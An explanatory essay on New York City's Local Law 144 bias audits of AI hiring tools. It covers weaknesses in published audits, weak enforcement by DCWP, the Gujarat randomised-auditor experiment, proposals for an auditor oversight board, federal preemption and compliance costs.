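A published audit may still reveal little about a tool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure because each audit reports ratios for many groups.

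Missing data was the most common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 applicants had not stated their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected. The selection rate for women would then be 45 out of 120, or 37.5 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. This worst case is unlikely, but readers of the audit cannot rule it out.

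About one in six reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. The law allows this when there are too few records, but some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will usually look fair to every group, even if the tool is biased.

More than half of the audits also contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. Although the law requires a new audit every year, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

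The city's rules mostly let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Hoodline (2026), the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

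One reason was that complaints got lost. State auditors rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

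DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Both reviews looked only at companies that had published something, so the findings don't cover employers that hadn't.

DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain about it. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

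The point about resources is fairer. Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, told the city council that DCWP was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). DCWP could have asked the city's technology office for help with suspected violations, but the Comptroller found that it had not.

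DCWP has since become much more assertive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More analysts should make it easier to spot a bad audit, but the department will find employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt only if it looks for them.

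The city has a similar problem with its own AI. Another state audit found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars an auditor from working for the employer or having a financial interest in it. But the employer or the provider can still choose and pay the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

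Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants.

About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Another team then repeated the measurements at some of the plants (back-checking). In the second year, auditors whose readings were accurate also earned more.

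The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit.

The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants differ from one another. This result matters more than the honest reports, which would have been of little use if the plants had carried on as before. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because most of the changes were introduced together.

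### How far the result applies to AI

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest as auditors in other industries, and it would be surprising if it did not affect them too. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which car owners favoured lenient emissions testers and auditors of suppliers went easier on factories they had inspected before.

But Gujarat's regulator knew which plants had to have an audit. Assigning auditors at random would do nothing about a New York employer that considers itself exempt, because that employer would never ask for an auditor.

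Gujarat also had a numerical limit and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it. An honest audit under Local Law 144 might find an impact ratio of 0.6, and the employer could keep using the tool until someone brought a discrimination case. Making audits more truthful would therefore probably change conduct less in New York than it did in Gujarat.

Back-checking might be easier for hiring tools than for chimneys. A second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same applicant records without a site visit, though she could not fill in missing data on applicants' race. An audit of a medical chatbot's safety would be much harder to back-check, because two honest auditors might test different things and disagree.

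### An oversight board for auditors

Raji and colleagues propose a public board to supervise AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing its books, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting it.

The AI board would set the scope and standards of audits and would discipline auditors who broke the rules. It could also stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues also see significant benefits in having a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund, much as in Gujarat.

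Auditors would need training and accreditation. One study in the review found that food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more consistent. The paper argues for accreditation by a professional body rather than a state licence, because licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work, and evidence that it improves quality is mixed.

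The board would also vet auditors, and those it approved would be guaranteed access to the systems they audit. This access need not expose trade secrets. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software through a special interface, so companies do not have to hand over their models. Auditors would file their reports in a register, where the public could read at least a summary, so an employer could no longer pay for an audit and then hide the findings.

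Even a small programme of back-checks could deter dishonest auditors. If the board rechecked a random 10 per cent of reports, an auditor who falsified 20 would face an 88 per cent chance that at least one would be rechecked.

New York would still need a way to find employers that wrongly claim to be exempt. The city could require each employer to file a signed list of its hiring tools, the weight it gives each one and its reasons for thinking any of them exempt. DCWP could then inspect a random sample. Proving that a statement is false would be much easier than working out why a web page is missing.

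### Postponement and federal displacement

Companies also have less reason to comply when they expect a duty to be delayed or abolished. New York postponed enforcement of Local Law 144 twice, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules days before they were due to start. A company that prepared on time paid for work its competitors could put off, so it may well wait next time.

In the United States, the federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling advisers to draft a law that would override state rules conflicting with the administration's policy. Goldberg Segalla's *As Artificial Intelligence Becomes More Self Regulated on Federal Level* explains that the order is not itself legislation and that Congress had not passed such a law when the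 firm wrote.

State and city rules still applied to employers in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, complained of their "compliance complexity". Its examples included Local Law 144 and an Illinois law, in force since January, that requires employers to give notice when they use AI and bans its discriminatory use. A single national standard would be simpler for companies that hire in many states, but job applicants would lose their current protection if Congress abolished the state rules before agreeing on a replacement.

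### Costs and paperwork

Opponents argue that these duties favour large companies. An audit costs roughly the same however many people an employer hires. If an audit cost $20,000, an invented figure, it would add $10 per hire for a company that hires 2,000 people a year and $2,000 per hire for one that hires ten. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that listed companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron, and accept that broad AI audits could be expensive for start-ups.

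Local Law 144 eases the burden on employers that use the same tool by letting them share an audit based on their pooled data. But a shared audit can hide what any one employer does. If one employer interviews everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 90, the same tool could be fair at the first and biased at the second.

The other complaint is that detailed rules produce paperwork. Raji and colleagues review studies of accounting which found that very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement. The New York audits with random scores, for example, met a requirement to publish numbers without testing anything. This is a strong argument against badly designed audits, but a weaker one against auditing in general, because the Gujarat reforms reduced pollution as well as improving the reports.

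### What a fair test would measure

To measure compliance, inspectors with legal powers would have to visit a random sample of employers and find out which ones use a covered tool, because a count of published reports doesn't show how many employers should have published one. If 80 of the 200 employers visited used such a tool and 20 of those 80 had published a proper audit, the compliance rate would be 25 per cent.

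The city could then copy the Gujarat experiment by letting half of the covered employers choose their auditors and assigning auditors to the rest. A second auditor would recheck every report. If 40 per cent of reports were seriously wrong under the present system and assigned auditors halved that share, about 80 employers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

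Researchers could test whether applicants benefit by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, before and after the audits, and counting the interview invitations. They should include employers that respond to the law by dropping their tools, since a return to biased recruiters could leave applicants worse off. They should also record what each employer spends per hire, to show the city whether small companies pay far more for the same improvement.
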